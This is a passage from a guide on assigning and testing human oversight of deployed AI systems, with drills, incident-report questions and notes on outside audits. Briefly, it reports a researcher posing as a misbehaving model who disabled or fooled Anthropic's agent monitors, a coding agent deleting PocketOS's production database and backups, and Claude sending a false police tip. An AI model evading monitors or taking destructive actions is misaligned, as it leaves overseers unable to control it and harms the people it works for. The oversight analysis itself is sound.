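| New model version | The error rates from earlier tests | Run the planted examples again |
| New permission or tool | How much damage the system can do, and how fast | Ask the owner whether they could still stop it in time |
| New vendor | Every disclaimer, contact and promise to send warnings | Collect the new vendor's limits before the old contract ends |
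| Departed owner | That anyone has accepted the duty | Return the duty to the default owner the same day |
| New use | That the table has the right rows | Ask what could go wrong that the old use could not cause |
| Change in a connected system | What the data mean | Ask both sides to explain the same field |

Somebody has to report each event, and the best person is usually whoever causes it. An administrator can tell the owners of the affected rows before giving an agent a new permission. The personnel department can search the table for an employee's name on their last day.

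New uses are harder to catch because they often begin without anyone deciding on them, as when human resources staff start using an assistant meant for summaries to compare candidates. An owner's workload can also grow unnoticed. Maria Lund, who took over the token failure, has four hours a week, or six minutes for each of 40 tokens. If the firm has 120 tokens a year later, she will have two minutes for each. An "owns" entry should therefore have an expiry date, after which the duty returns to the default owner unless the current owner accepts it again.

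Reopening every row after every update would take too much time, so it helps to state in advance which changes should not require a new assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic argued for applying its conclusions to future models within a specified scope. The firm in the contract case could do the same on a small scale. Its buyer's duty might stay the same after any model update, provided that the assistant gets no new tools and omits no more clauses than before when tested on the same 20 contracts.

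### A drill with times

Planting omissions in a buyer's summaries measures how many the buyer finds. In a drill, the organiser plants a single failure and tracks it through the organisation to find out who notices it, who acts and how long each step takes. The organiser needs a harmless example, a time limit, and a colleague who knows about the drill and can call it off.

At the shop, the organiser buys a $30 kettle under an invented name, keeps it, and gives the courier an empty box to return. The record might look like this:

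| Time | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:00 | The driver collects the empty box | Organiser |
| Tuesday 10:04 | The agent refunds $30 | Organiser; the amount is too small to raise an alert |
| Wednesday 09:10 | A warehouse worker opens the box and records "empty" | Warehouse |
| Thursday 15:40 | A support worker sees the refund beside the warehouse note and emails the named owner in the project team | Support staff |
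| Friday 11:20 | A colleague covering for the owner, who is on leave, reads the email | Project team |
| Friday 11:45 | The colleague switches off automatic refunds for returns | Project team |
| Monday 14:00 | The team makes the agent wait for the warehouse's own scan and starts listing earlier refunds that went out too soon | Project team |

The shop took about 23 hours to notice the failure, another 50 hours to tell somebody who could stop it, and 25 minutes to stop it. In that time, if the shop handles 20 returns a day, the agent would have refunded about 60 parcels too early. The project team could truthfully have told a reviewer that it can stop the agent within half an hour, but most of the delay was in getting word from the warehouse to the team. The simplest fix is to copy every "empty" note to an inbox that somebody reads when the owner is away. The shop should then repeat the drill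 with a different order.

METR (2026) describes a more demanding exercise in its June progress report. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI model to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same. A drill like the shop's also times the people who have to respond, which this exercise did not do.

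Some signs that a duty exists only on paper are visible without a drill. The alerts may go to the mailbox of someone who has left, or the owner may have written a year of weekly "no issues" entries on the morning of the annual review. An owner who hears about every failure from somebody else is probably not looking. A log with no failures is harder to interpret, because there may have been none. Planting a failure is a quick way to check whether the owner would catch one.

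### Whether upkeep turns into paperwork

A sceptic could fairly object that expiry dates, event reports and drill records give busy people more forms to fill in. Staff who must reconfirm eight rows after every update will soon do it without reading them. The Nimrod had plenty of safety documents, and Haddon-Cave complained of "paper safety".

The reply is that a drill tests what people do. An owner can sign a form without checking anything, but in a drill the shop's agent keeps paying until somebody switches it off. This works as long as the drill is realistic. A manager who wants good results can plant an obvious example on a quiet day, and staff who expect a reprimand for failing will learn to recognize drills instead of real failures. Somebody other than the owner should therefore choose the example and the date, and the shop should treat a slow response as a reason to change the arrangement.

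The objection is stronger against meetings where people only confirm what is already in the table. The shop could cancel most of those and spend the time on drills. With eight failure types and one drill a year for each, it would run a drill about every six and a half weeks. By comparing drill times, the shop could see whether its response is getting faster, though not whether it is losing less money.

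### What an incident report has to contain

Real failures can provide the same evidence as drills if incident reports record it. An ordinary report covers what happened, what harm it did and what caused it. To reveal a gap in oversight, the report also has to identify the layer that could have detected the failure earliest and the layer that each party thought was monitoring for it.

A report on a near miss should also include what prevented the harm. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police did little damage because their website marked it as spam. Anthropic did not control that filter and could not count on another website having one.

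The investigator should question each party separately, before they have agreed on a common account. "Who did you think would catch this?" is a better question than "Who should have caught this?", which invites people to defend themselves. For the loss of PocketOS's database, the answers would look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which layer could first have seen the danger? | Railway, which designed the deletion command and explained its effects to another customer eleven days earlier |
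| Who did PocketOS think was watching? | Railway, by limiting the token, and Cursor, by stopping destructive commands |
| Who did Railway think was watching? | Whoever called its API |
| Who did Cursor and Anthropic think was watching? | Unknown |
| Who had accepted a duty to confirm deletions requested by software? | Nobody |

Two public databases of AI incidents have no field for who was supposed to be overseeing the system. The AI Incident Database lists the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the parties allegedly harmed, and collects press reports about each case. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classifies incidents by type. Its entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, lists the AI principles involved, the industries, the people affected, the types of harm, the business function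 and the system's task.

The OECD entry also needs checking against fuller accounts. Its AI-generated summary repeats the headlines' mistaken figure of a 30-hour outage. The entry lists real estate among the industries, but PocketOS's customers rent out cars.

The databases' fields suit their main purpose, showing what kinds of harm occur and where. The compilers rely heavily on news stories, and journalists seldom learn what each company believed about the others. A company may also be reluctant to publish those beliefs, because a claimant could use them in court. The most useful version of an incident report may therefore have to stay inside the organisation, which can still send the vendor the parts about the vendor's product.

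### Outside reviewers have limits too

An outside reviewer is another layer of oversight, so the record should include what the reviewer examined and what it could not. Those limits can change from one review to the next, as they did in METR's work on Anthropic in autumn 2026.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concerns catastrophic risks, so it would be little help to a customer worried about missing clauses. In a section on the risk that misaligned models cause catastrophic harm, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the harm. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses only that section.

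The reviewers' best guess, published on 20 October, was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. A more capable model would weaken that reason, so the finding needs to be revisited sooner than the word "low" suggests. The report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. By the time the review appeared 97 days later, Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.

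Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the company's reasoning but not check it against the underlying records. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments, none to their conclusions.

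METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed in the assessment that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers advance faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared on 5 November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning.

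An organisation that relies on an outside review should record both what the reviewers saw and what they were free to publish. The public could read the whole October review, but its reviewers had seen little. Although the November reviewers had seen a great deal, the public had to take much of their review on trust.

Outside review can help uncover problems before the reviewers have read anything, because staff may find them while gathering the material. Staff found the fourth break-in described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) this way.

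### Auditors for six AI companies

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced deadlines that it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The six had signed an accord on AI with the administration in September, but it contained no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has now committed to do:

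| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce which technical controls it will add, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for these controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check whether the company is complying |

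Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is not binding. The listed commitment is only to hire an auditor, and it doesn't specify which models the auditor will cover, what evidence it may see or whether it may publish its findings. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, a month before it must have any minimum standards for the auditor to check.

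In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra considers outside evaluators valuable but worries that talk of auditing is premature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor assessing that risk would have to rely heavily on judgment.

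Her objection applies less to simpler questions. An auditor can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, or plant an alert on a Friday night and time the response, without a theory of how people might lose control of AI. We don't yet know whether the six companies will let their auditors do either. Until we do, a customer that adds a column for the auditor to its coverage table should mark the cells "silent".
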